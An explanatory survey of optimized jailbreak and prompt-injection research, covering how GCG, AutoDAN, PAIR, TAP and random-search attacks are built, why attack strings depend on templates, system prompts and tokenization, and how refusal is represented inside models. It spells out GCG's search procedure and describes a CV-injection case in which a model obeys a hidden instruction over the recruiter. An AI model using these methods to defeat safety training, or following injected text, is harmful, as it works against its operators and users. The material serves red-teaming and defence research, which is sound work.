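# How optimized jailbreaks respond to changed system prompts, chat templates and agent scaffolds

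## What is an optimized jailbreak, and what text surrounds it?

An optimized jailbreak is text that a computer search has built to make a language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Companies train their AI assistants to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. Users of the early chatbots soon found wordings that got around this training, often by asking the model to play a character without rules, and these became known as jailbreaks. Writing them by hand is slow, and a wording that works on one model may fail on its successor. From 2023 on, researchers used search programs to write them. Such a program proposes changes to a string of text, scores each version by how close it brings the model to the forbidden answer, and keeps the versions that score best. The finished attack string may be readable prose or gibberish, depending on the method.

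The program scores the string within a context, meaning the other text that the model receives around it. When the model is in use, this context can include the operator's instructions, the markup of the conversation, descriptions of tools, and documents that the software has fetched. Whoever runs the search has to choose one context, and the score may not hold when the same model receives the string in another.

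### How a model's input is put together

A chat model reads and writes a single sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments, even though the chat window shows separate messages. *Chat templates*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, calls this the critical insight for understanding chat models, which continue a sequence of tokens just as models without chat training do. The software around the model stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. A chat template turns this list into one string and adds control tokens that mark where each message starts and who is speaking. Templates can differ even between models built on the same base model. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but the first encloses user messages in a pair of instruction marks and the second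 puts a role label before each message. Hugging Face warns that these models perform drastically worse with the wrong control tokens.

OpenAI documents the template of its open-weight gpt-oss models with an example in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. Just before the model answers, its input consists of the following parts, joined end to end.

| Part of the input, in order | Content in the weather example | Who supplies it | Can an attacker write it? |
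|---|---|---|---|
| System message | The model's identity, its knowledge cutoff, the date, the reasoning effort | The operator, in OpenAI's set form | Normally not |
| Developer message (what most people call the system prompt) | An instruction to be friendly, and definitions of three functions | The operator | Normally not |
| User message | The question about the weather | The user | Yes, when the user is the attacker |
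| Reasoning and tool call | A note that the weather function is needed, and a call naming the city | The model | Only by influencing the model |
| Tool result | A short record stating that it is sunny | The software, from an outside source | Yes, when the attacker can write to that source |
| Opening of the assistant's turn | Markers only | The template | Only where the interface allows it |

The last row is short but important, because without the markers that open the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Some interfaces also let the caller write the first words of the reply, which is called prefilling. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do the same by editing the template.

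The scaffold, the software that supplies the model with prompts and tools and acts on its output, adds the tool result to the input. The model can only write a request for a weather function. As Hugging Face's *Tool use* explains, the surrounding program has to run the function and append both the call and the result to the chat history. The scaffold also passes the name, arguments and description of every tool through the template, so two scaffolds with different tools produce different inputs from the same question. An agent is a model that works through a task in many such steps, and its input grows with each one.

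OpenAI's documentation ranks the roles to settle conflicts between instructions: system first, then developer, user, assistant and tool. Models learn to follow this ranking, but nothing in their architecture enforces it. As Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, only the markers separate an operator's instruction from a line in a retrieved email, and both pass through the same attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others.

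### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Two rows of the table list text that an outsider can readily write, and each corresponds to a kind of attack. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, who types into the user message and wants output that the model's developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read on someone else's behalf. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. Approving a CV is not forbidden in itself, and the harm comes from the model following the candidate's instruction instead of the recruiter's.

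People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections, as Simon Willison (2024) complained, and the difference affects what an experiment measures. A jailbreak has to overcome refusal training, while an injection has to compete with the user's task, and the injection's author typically controls neither the system prompt nor the user's message. Both attacks nonetheless depend on the same fact about the input. David C explains that inside the model there are no "data" and no "instructions", only a next token to predict. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models cannot reliably tell privileged text from user text by its role tags. The same search methods therefore work for both attacks, and researchers have adapted several of them from jailbreaking to injection with modest changes.

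Attackers also differ in their access to the model. With white-box access, they have the weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output would shift under small changes to the input. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. Some commercial interfaces have fallen between the two by also returning the probabilities of the tokens the model generates.

### The attack as an optimization problem

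Hofer and colleagues write the model's input as

x = C(x_fixed, x_adv)

where x_adv is the attack string, x_fixed is everything else, and C is the operation that places the one inside the other. Their setting is injection, so x_fixed contains the system prompt, the user's query and the tool definitions. In a jailbreak it contains the system prompt and, as a rule, the forbidden request itself, to which the attacker attaches the string. The attacker then chooses

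x_adv* = argmax P_θ(y* | C(x_fixed, x_adv))

The goal is to find, among all possible strings, the one that makes the target output y* most probable given the whole assembled input. Here θ denotes the model's weights, and P_θ(y* | x) is the probability of the first target token multiplied by that of the second given the first, and so on to the end of y*.

Optimized jailbreaks usually target a statement that leads into the harmful output, rather than the output itself. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) target a short opening in which the model agrees and repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is how to" followed by the task. They avoid targeting a full answer because it would tie the search to one of many acceptable wordings and suit only a single request. Once a model has begun by agreeing, it usually goes on to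 answer. They also avoid targeting the first word alone, because a string could then succeed by changing the subject to something harmless that would also make the model say "sure". For agents, Hofer and colleagues target a plain sentence announcing the attacker's action, since the exact code of a tool call is long and breaks easily.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced, is still the field's reference point. It needs white-box access. With the original experimental settings, it runs as follows:

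1. Reserve 20 token positions for the attack string and fill them with a placeholder. Assemble the complete input around them, context included.
2. Compute the loss, −log P_θ(y* | x), which falls as the target opening becomes more probable.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the token at each of the 20 positions. This gives, for every token in the vocabulary, an estimate of how much the loss would change if that token stood there instead.
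4. At each position, keep the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates.
5. Build 512 variants of the string, each with one swap: a random position, and a random choice from the 256 tokens kept for it.
6. Run the model on all 512 variants and keep the one with the lowest loss.
7. Go back to step 2, and stop after 500 rounds.

Steps 5 and 6 are needed because the gradient is only a linear approximation. Tokens are discrete, so a swap is never a small change, and the estimate can be badly wrong. An older method, AutoPrompt, picked one position in advance each round and tried swaps only there. GCG considers all positions at once, which had a large effect on results. GCG made the small open model Vicuna-7B output an exact harmful string for 88% of the strings tested, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had more thorough safety training, GCG succeeded for 57% and AutoPrompt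 for 3%. Zou and colleagues left each model's default conversation template unchanged in these experiments, so the percentages measure the attack strings' success only in the context they were optimized for.

It is unclear how much the gradient contributes. Hofer and colleagues attacked an agent built on Qwen3-4B with random token proposals in place of the gradient and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. The attack succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% with the gradient. They suspect that the loss surface in this task is too rough for local information to help much. If so, white-box access helps an attacker less than one would expect, at least in this kind of search, though it still allows unlimited private attempts.

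### Searches that do without gradients

The simplest alternative is random search. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) describes a method now often called LAA. It starts from a handwritten prompt, appends 25 tokens, changes a few neighbouring ones at random, and keeps the change if it raises the probability that the reply begins with a word such as "Sure". On Llama-2-Chat-7B, the handwritten prompt alone never worked. Random search raised the success rate to 50% on 50 requests, and using strings found for easy requests as starting points for hard ones raised it to 100%.

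*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a genetic algorithm to optimize jailbreaks. It starts with a jailbreak that a person wrote and has a language model produce variants. It scores each variant by the same target probability that GCG uses, then swaps sentences and words between the better ones over many generations. The output stays readable, so it gets past filters that catch GCG's strings by looking for improbable text.

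Other methods use a second language model to run the search. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker model tries again using all the earlier prompts, answers and scores. Successful attacks on Vicuna-13B took ten queries on average, compared with about 256,000 for GCG. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into TAP, which develops several variants of each prompt, discards those that look unpromising before they reach the target, and carries only the best-scoring ones into the next round.

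### Measuring success

Researchers report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal. This rate depends on how they judge success. Many studies of GCG counted an attempt as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrases. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, compared this rule with GPT-4o's judgment of the same attacks. For the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the ASR was 93.3% by the phrase rule and 62.6% by GPT-4o's judgment. Model judges also make mistakes. Chao and colleagues checked six judges against a panel of three experts, and the one they adopted for its low rate of false alarms missed 47% of the real jailbreaks.

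Attack success can be measured more reliably for agents. Hofer and colleagues ran their attacks in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with email, banking, travel and messaging tools, where a program checks afterwards whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. The success rate still depends on how it is counted. When TAP attacked GPT-5 with a string tailored to each case, 4.5% of individual runs succeeded, but when the researchers repeated the whole attack four times, it succeeded at least once in about 14% of cases. The higher figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying, and the lower one when they get a single chance.

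### What attackers use in 2025 and 2026

GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP all date from 2023, when the target models were far weaker. GCG's success on newer models varies. Tan and colleagues ran GCG on GPT-OSS-20B with a smaller search budget than the original and got an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.0% with standard harmful requests and 12.3% with harmful coding requests. Hofer and colleagues found that GCG reached 23.0% on Qwen3-4B when tailored to each task, while TAP reached 44.6% in less than half the computing time. GCG strings built on small open models worked on GPT-5 less than 1% of the time.

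Researchers still use the method, though. *SoK* lists Faster-GCG among the attacks of 2026. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) raise the success rate of several GCG variants by following many short search paths and continuing only the promising ones. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) still uses GCG and AutoDAN as its standard attacks. Convenience must be part of the reason, since the code is public and everyone can compare against it.

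The newer work mostly trains the attacker. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) describes the general scheme, in which a program receives the current prompt or dialogue, chooses a way to rewrite it, and gets a reward that depends on the target's reply. Over many rounds, it learns which rewrites work. *Red-TTT* (2026) points out that these attackers' weights are frozen before they are used on a particular request, so if an attacker rarely produces prompts that would succeed, more queries seldom help. *Red-TTT* keeps updating the weights during the attack. The distinction between white-box and black-box methods has also become less clear. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaking in the age of agents, includes a black-box attack called TriageFuzz that is guided by refusal signals in a second model, whose weights the attacker has.

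### Knowing the weights without knowing the context

In all of this, the searcher either knew x_fixed or could query the system that contains it. Hofer and colleagues give their attacker full knowledge of the prompt templates and tool definitions, following the principle in cryptography that one should assume the adversary knows the design. This assumption is sensible for testing a defence because it errs on the side of caution, but it errs towards optimism for someone who has to rely on the attack.

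A developer's model may be running outside the developer's control, under a scaffold built by a stranger or by the model itself. The developer has an exact copy of the weights, so they know P_θ completely and can compute any gradient. But they don't know the system prompt, the template, the tools or the agent's history, which make up most of the expression that the search is supposed to maximize. The developer can invent a context and optimize a string for it, but that string may not work in the real one.

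## Why does an attack string depend on the text around it?

A search program scores an attack string in one context, and the score does not distinguish features of that context that will recur from those that will not. When GCG swaps a token, the swap may lower the loss only because of the last word of the request or a phrase in the system prompt, but the program still keeps it. This is overfitting, which usually means that a model has fitted the quirks of its training data. Here the training data can be a single example.

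### Overfitting to one context

Small changes in context can have large effects because the probability of the target opening is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Suppose the opening has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 in the original context. The whole opening then has a probability of about 0.73. If a new system prompt lowers each token's probability to 0.5, the opening's probability falls to 0.125. With ten tokens, the same change lowers it from about 0.35 to about 0.001. These invented numbers somewhat overstate the harm to the attack, because a model can comply using different words, and a model that always picks the most likely token will still produce the opening if each target token remains the most likely.

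*AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against transferred attacks, offers some evidence that searches overfit. It tested GCG suffixes (attack strings placed after the request), each optimized for one harmful request to Mistral-7B, on 29 other requests. The suffix that transferred best worked on 93.1% of them, more than any suffix with a low loss, even though its own search had ended with a fairly high loss. The proposed explanation is that long optimization fits a suffix to the exact tokens of its own request, while a less optimized suffix pushes the model in a broader direction that works for many requests. This is a hypothesis, and it is based largely on one suffix. Stopping the search early also doesn't guarantee better transfer. A suffix from only ten rounds of search transferred to 30% of requests, below the 51.3% that *AnchorRep* reports for the undefended model overall.

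Overfitting also appears in attacks on agents. *Learning to Inject* (2026) tested an existing method called RL-Hammer against GPT-5-nano on eight combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task. RL-Hammer succeeded on the two from banking, the setting in which it had been trained, and failed on the six from other settings, though eight cases are a small sample.

### How suffixes take over the last template tokens

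Overfitting describes the search but doesn't explain what the finished string does inside the model. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) give the most detailed account of this for GCG in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They collected 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, each optimized against a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions to make nearly 900,000 prompts. They call the share of instructions a suffix works on its universality. Most suffixes had a universality above 2%, and the strongest had between 20% and 60%.

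In a model of this kind, information reaches a token only from the tokens before it. A few template tokens sit between the suffix and the reply, closing the user's turn and opening the assistant's. The suffix can therefore influence the reply directly or through these tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and stopped the template tokens from attending to the suffix in every layer, and almost all the jailbreaks failed. Blocking the suffix's direct route to the opening words of the reply only occasionally made a difference.

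The template tokens appear to affect more than whether the reply begins with "Sure". When the researchers wrote an agreeing opening into the reply themselves, blocking the route to the template tokens still defeated more than 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes. They also ran the test in reverse, with 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same instruction. They copied the attention layers' output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

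To measure how strongly a suffix acts on these tokens, they defined a dominance score. At the last template token, each attention layer adds up contributions from all the tokens so far into one vector, Y. If Y_T is the sum of the contributions from some group of tokens T, the score is

D_T = ⟨Y_T, Y⟩ / ‖Y‖²

This score is the share of Y that the group of tokens supplies, measured along Y's direction, and the shares of all tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other suffixes of similar length, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the harmful instruction's share fell to almost zero in some layers. The researchers call this hijacking.

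Suffixes that hijacked more strongly were also more universal. The rank correlation was moderate, at 0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma2 and 0.62 in layer 21 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Gemma2 the pattern held even among attacks that ended in refusal, so it is not only because successful attacks differ internally from failed ones. Universality also rose when GCG's objective included a term that strengthened hijacking by rewarding attention from the template tokens to the suffix. The average increased from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, with a smaller gain on Qwen2.5, from 35.1% to 38.6%.

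The researchers also tried suppressing it. They ranked the contributions from the user's input to the template tokens by attention score and scaled the top 1% down to a tenth of their size. The attack success rate fell from 60% to 9.3% on Gemma2, 16.3% on Qwen2.5 and 23.7% on Llama-3.1, while scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. The researchers set the 60% starting rate themselves by building the test set so that 60% of its prompts were known to work.

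Ben-Tov and colleagues used the models' default templates in all these experiments, so they did not test whether a suffix weakens when the template changes. It is reasonable to infer that it would, since the search tuned the suffix to act on particular tokens and another template replaces them with different ones. However, GCG suffixes also seemed to reduce the influence of the template tokens *before* the user's message, where the system prompt normally goes. From this, one might infer that a strongly hijacking suffix could also reduce the system prompt's influence and be less sensitive to its wording.

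### Safety decisions in the template region

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that safety training gives a handful of formatting tokens their large influence over refusal. The same tokens appear between every request and every reply, so a model can learn a shortcut in which signs of harm are collected at these positions and compliance or refusal is determined there. They call this template-anchored safety alignment.

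The researchers studied six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. When a request was harmful, the models' attention tended to shift from the words of the request to the template region. Attention alone does not show that a model relies on what it attends to, so the researchers also took the internal states a model computed at the template positions for a harmful request and replaced them with those it computed there for a harmless one. Doing this in a few important attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, moved the model strongly towards compliance. Replacing the states at the positions of the request itself had little effect.

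Leong and colleagues then kept the template states overwritten while the models wrote their replies. The models complied about as often as they did under three established jailbreaks, and sometimes more often, although the wording of the request had not changed. This shows that the template region can determine whether a model complies. The intervention needs access to the model's internals, so a user could not do it through a chat window.

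Simply leaving out the template tokens after the instruction has a milder effect. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, measured how often three models refused harmful instructions with and without them:

| Model | Refusal rate with the tokens | Refusal rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
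| Qwen2-7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The models still refused most of the requests, so refusal does not depend on these tokens alone. Zhao and colleagues also found that internal states at the last token of the instruction grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last template token grouped mainly by whether the model went on to refuse. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the model's internal representation of the request as harmful largely intact.

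An earlier paper seems to point the other way. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) compared how models represent harmful and normal requests layer by layer, and switching from one template to another barely changed the result. It concluded that models decide whether to refuse from the content of the instruction alone. I find this less convincing than the other evidence on the narrower question of behaviour, 

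because a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it. Small template changes can certainly alter behaviour: in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024), one added space at the template's end was enough to jailbreak six of eight open models.

If template anchoring is right, changing the template can affect an attack string in two opposite ways. It can remove the tokens the string was tuned to act on, which would weaken the attack, or it can make the model less likely to refuse, which would help even a mediocre string. The theory does not predict which effect will be larger.

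Leong and colleagues also tried to make refusal less dependent on the template. They monitored the model's internal state for signs of harmful content as it replied, and added a signal that triggers refusal when they found any. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced PAIR's success rate from 94.3% to 11.9%. It also reduced the success rate of AmpleGCG, a model trained to generate GCG-style suffixes, from 62.3% to 5.7%. They call the method a proof of concept because it leaves the learned shortcut in place. They do not claim that every safety-trained model has the problem.

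### Movement away from the refusal direction

Researchers can also describe geometrically what a suffix changes at these positions. At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched this space for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models. For each layer and each template token after the instruction, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. They then kept the resulting vector that controlled refusal best.

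When the researchers removed the resulting refusal direction from all of a model's activations, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless ones, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga. They then tested a GCG suffix on Qwen 1.8B with 128 harmful instructions. The suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to refusal shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. This fits the hijacking account, but the evidence comes from one suffix on one model.

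Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found typical similarities between them of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction. Steering a model along any of them still had much the same effect, so a single direction remains a useful approximation.

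Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used this axis to study why some suffixes work on requests they were not optimized for. They generated 10,000 GCG suffixes each for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, and used 100 existing ones each for Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. Let v be the refusal direction, a the activation for a request alone, and a′ the activation once the suffix follows it. They measured three things:

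- **Refusal connectivity**, ⟨a, v⟩: how far along the refusal direction the request lies without a suffix.
- **Suffix push**, ⟨a, v⟩ − ⟨a′, v⟩: how far the suffix moves it back.
- **Orthogonal shift**: how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to v.

In a regression with all three factors, a larger push and a larger orthogonal shift were associated with more success on all four models, and the push usually mattered most. Requests that lay further along the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak on three of the four models. The similarity in meaning between two requests was a weak predictor of whether a suffix would transfer between them. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimized for but worked on others.

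The three measures leave much unexplained. The regression's fit, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.07 for Vicuna to 0.28 for Qwen. When Ball and colleagues added suffix push to GCG's objective on Llama-3.2, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but fell below the original rate when they gave push too much weight. So push probably contributes to success, but maximizing it is not enough.

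These experiments varied the request and the model but not the system prompt or template, so applying their results to a new context requires a simple inference. After the suffix, the activation lies at ⟨a, v⟩ minus the push, and the attack tends to succeed when the result is low. A new context can raise ⟨a, v⟩, as some system prompts may do, or reduce the push, which the model computes from the whole input. A string that only just succeeded in its original context then fails, while one that pushed much further than necessary may still work. This would explain why two strings with the same success rate during optimization can perform very differently in other contexts.

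### The same characters can become different tokens

The surrounding text can also change how the attack string is split into tokens. An attacker normally sends characters, and the target system's tokenizer divides them into tokens, often joining characters that commonly occur together. If a request ends in "light" and the attack string begins with "ning", with nothing between them, a tokenizer that has a single token for "lightning" may merge the two, even though the search may have treated them as separate tokens. The model then receives a sequence that the search never scored.

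As a partial safeguard, GCG converts each candidate suffix to text and back into tokens, and drops candidates whose tokens change, unless all of them do, according to *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025). *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing attacks, reports that earlier software checked only the suffix, so it missed tokens that merge where the suffix meets the request or the template. A suffix with this problem works when a researcher feeds tokens directly to the model, but no text input can produce the same tokens.

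*AdversariaLLM* tokenizes the whole conversation at once instead. Across 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidates, this caught 2% more impossible sequences than existing checks. The problem affected 94% of runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older checks were impossible. Together with other corrections, such as to spaces and end-of-turn tokens, the change raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the weights, data and attack algorithm unchanged.

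Even the better check covers only the conversation used in the search. Another scaffold may put a quotation mark, a line break or a word directly beside the string and create a new token merge. The merge may change only one or two tokens at the edge, but a GCG string is often just 20 tokens long, and the search selected those tokens for their combined effect. Some templates also insert the current date, as *AdversariaLLM* points out, so a model's input can change from day to day without anyone editing the prompt.

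### Nonsense strings and readable ones

Retokenization should weaken nonsense strings most, because they have no ordinary meaning and their effect depends on the exact tokens. A readable sentence usually keeps its meaning when a word at its edge splits differently or someone adds a space. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), which attacks models that grade other models' answers, reports the perplexity of both kinds of string, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. GCG's strings had perplexities between a million and a hundred million, while strings sampled from the model itself had perplexities between 1 and 100.

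Nonsense strings also tend to be closely fitted to the models they were optimized against. Counting only cases where the original attack had worked, the GCG injections that Hofer and colleagues built on Qwen3-4B succeeded roughly 25% to 36% of the time within the Qwen family, but almost never on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. These tests changed the model rather than the context, but a string that exploits particular features of one model may well exploit particular features of its context too.

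Readable strings depend on context because their meaning has to fit it. An injection written as a notice from a bank fits the task of an agent that is paying bills, but looks out of place when the agent is fixing software. A string that names a tool fails if the scaffold doesn't offer that tool, and a system prompt can contradict a readable argument. Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that handwritten jailbreaks had lower dominance scores than GCG suffixes, so they may leave the surrounding instructions with more influence. Nonsense strings are therefore probably more sensitive to changes in characters and markup, while readable ones are more sensitive to changes in the task and the operator's instructions.

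Attackers can combine handwritten jailbreaks with GCG. Ben-Tov and colleagues started GCG from a handwritten jailbreak instead of a row of exclamation marks. The suffixes hijacked the template tokens more strongly from the beginning of the search, and in most cases the final suffixes worked on more instructions.

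## How much does changing only the system prompt matter?

A researcher can isolate the effect of a system prompt by finishing an attack under one prompt and then sending the identical text to the same model under others. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with seven open models in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They write the attack success rate as ASR(m, a, s), where m is the model, a is the attack and s is the state that the earlier context has put the model in. Most jailbreak studies keep s at one default setting, so they cannot measure its effect.

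The researchers used PAIR, LAA and AutoDAN to attack each model in its default state with 50 harmful requests. They then replayed the finished attacks under five other system prompts, which came from earlier work on giving language models personalities. Each prompt describes one of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and none mentions refusing requests. The extraversion prompt, for example, describes the model as friendly, assertive and cheerful.

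The models always picked the most likely next token (temperature 0), so random sampling could not cause differences between prompts. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. On 100 test replies, it agreed with a panel of three experts 92% of the time. The researchers also sent the harmful requests without any attack, and none succeeded under any of the six prompts. The personalities therefore do not disable refusal by themselves, but they can change whether an attack gets past it.

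### Increases and decreases

LAA's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% (1 of 50 requests) under the default prompt to 58% (29 of 50) under the conscientiousness prompt. AutoDAN's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2% under the agreeableness prompt. The table gives these two cases and LAA's results on the other six models.

| Attack and model | Default ASR | Lowest of the five | Highest of the five | Stability index |
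|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA, Llama-2-7B | 2% | 10% | 58% | 0.600 |
| LAA, Llama-2-13B | 14% | 6% | 38% | 0.802 |
| LAA, Llama-3-8B | 88% | 72% | 84% | 0.881 |
| LAA, Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 38% | 86% | 0.621 |
| LAA, Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 90% | 96% | 0.956 |
| LAA, Mistral-7B | 98% | 92% | 100% | 0.950 |
| LAA, Vicuna-7B | 96% | 94% | 98% | 0.977 |
| AutoDAN, Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 2% | 58% | 0.630 |

No personality prompt consistently helped or hindered attacks, and the effects would have been hard to guess from the prompts' wording. The conscientiousness prompt tells the model to be cautious and consider the consequences of its actions, yet it greatly helped LAA on Llama-2-7B. On the same model, it left AutoDAN's ASR at 16% and reduced PAIR's from 4% to 2%. The agreeableness prompt almost eliminated AutoDAN's success on Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 8% to 18% on Mistral.

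Park and colleagues emphasize that in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities gave a higher ASR than the default. That is about what we would expect if the default were one of six interchangeable prompts, because one of the other five would then have the highest ASR about five times in six (leaving ties aside), or in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. In nine of the 18, the gain was also only one or two requests (2 or 4 percentage points).

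The average over all 21 combinations and all five personalities was 38.2%, compared with 37.8% under the default prompt. Changing the system prompt often made a large difference but did not consistently favour the attacker. These results suggest that someone who has to send a fixed string into an unknown context has about the same chance of success on average, with much more uncertainty about any particular target.

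### The stability index

Park and colleagues propose an index of how much the ASR varies between states:

SSI = 1 − 2 × SD

Here SD is the standard deviation of the ASR, written as a fraction, across the default and the five personalities. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.5, so the index runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means a more stable ASR. For LAA on Llama-2-7B, the six rates are 2%, 14%, 58%, 16%, 10% and 44%, with a mean of 24%. Their standard deviation is 20 points, or 0.20, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.60.

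The index distinguishes models that score similarly in a standard test. LAA's default ASR was 88% on Llama-3-8B and 90% on Llama-3.1-8B, but ASR varied far more on Llama-3.1-8B.

A high index does not mean a model is safe. Qwen2.5, Mistral and Vicuna all score at least 0.95 under LAA because the attack nearly always works on them. Results for the same models varied more under weaker attacks. PAIR's ASR ranged from 12% to 26% on Mistral and from 26% to 40% on Vicuna. Llama-3-8B gets a perfect score under AutoDAN because AutoDAN never succeeded on it.

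The three models' results under LAA fit the idea that an attack survives a change of context if it originally succeeded by a wide margin. However, a high default ASR does not reliably indicate a wide margin. LAA worked on 90% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B by default but on only 38% under the extraversion prompt.

### Everyday role prompts and small changes of wording

Because few operators tell a model that it is neurotic, Park and colleagues also tried LAA with 15 role prompts from a public collection, such as instructions to act as an English tutor or a backend engineer. They drew these at random from 51 prompts that met their criteria for length and content. On Llama-2-13B, the ASR was 14% with the default prompt and ranged from 4% with a performance engineer prompt to 64% with a philosophy tutor prompt. With eight of the 15 prompts, the ASR stayed within 6 points of the default.

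On the smaller Llama-2-7B, the ASR with these prompts ranged from 10% to 86%, with a median of 60%, compared with 2% by default. The risky roles also differed between the two models. A frontend developer prompt raised the ASR to 68% on the smaller model but lowered it to 6% on the larger one. Across all 15 prompts, the rank correlation between the two models was close to zero, so even a test on a closely related model would not have shown which roles to worry about.

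The researchers then checked whether the meaning of a prompt matters or only its wording. They had GPT-4o rewrite each personality prompt using synonyms, and kept ten versions of each that were close to the original in meaning and length. They replayed LAA on Llama-2-13B under all 50 versions.

| Trait | ASR with the original prompt | Mean ASR over ten rewordings | Range over the rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
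| Openness | 38% | 46.8% | 40–56% |
| Neuroticism | 22% | 36.8% | 24–46% |
| Extraversion | 18% | 34.8% | 26–48% |
| Conscientiousness | 14% | 20.0% | 12–30% |
| Agreeableness | 6% | 18.4% | 8–32% |

The traits ranked in the same order as before, and the trait accounted for 73.5% of the variance among the 50 prompts. Park and colleagues conclude that a prompt's meaning has a consistent effect when the model and attack are fixed. But wording matters too. For four of the five traits, all ten rewordings gave a higher ASR than the original, and one version of the extraversion prompt raised it from 18% to 48%. A defender who knew only the general meaning of a hidden system prompt could therefore misjudge the ASR by 30 percentage points.

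### Checking the largest effect

The increase from 2% to 58% is the largest of 105 comparisons, so it needs checking on other requests. Park and colleagues repeated the test on all 520 requests in AdvBench, the set from which the original 50 came. The ASR rose from 1.5% to 53.9% under the conscientiousness prompt, so the original result was not due to the smaller sample. The most resistant requests were those about terrorism, 67% of which failed under every prompt, and child endangerment, 60% of which did, compared with 12% of requests for malicious software.

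On two other sets of harmful requests, however, LAA never succeeded on Llama-2-7B under any of the six prompts. Some smaller effects were more consistent across the sets. On Llama-2-13B, the openness prompt gave the highest ASR and the agreeableness prompt the lowest on all three sets. On Llama-3.1-8B, the extraversion prompt reduced LAA's ASR from 90% to 38% on the first set, from 97% to 69% on the second and from 90% to 60% on the third.

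The 2% starting point is also strange, since Andriushchenko and colleagues reported 100% for LAA on the same model. They sampled replies at temperature 1, which explains part of the gap, as Park and colleagues measured a default ASR of 20% at that temperature. With LAA, the differences between prompts were smaller at temperature 1 than at temperature 0, but with AutoDAN they grew as temperature rose.

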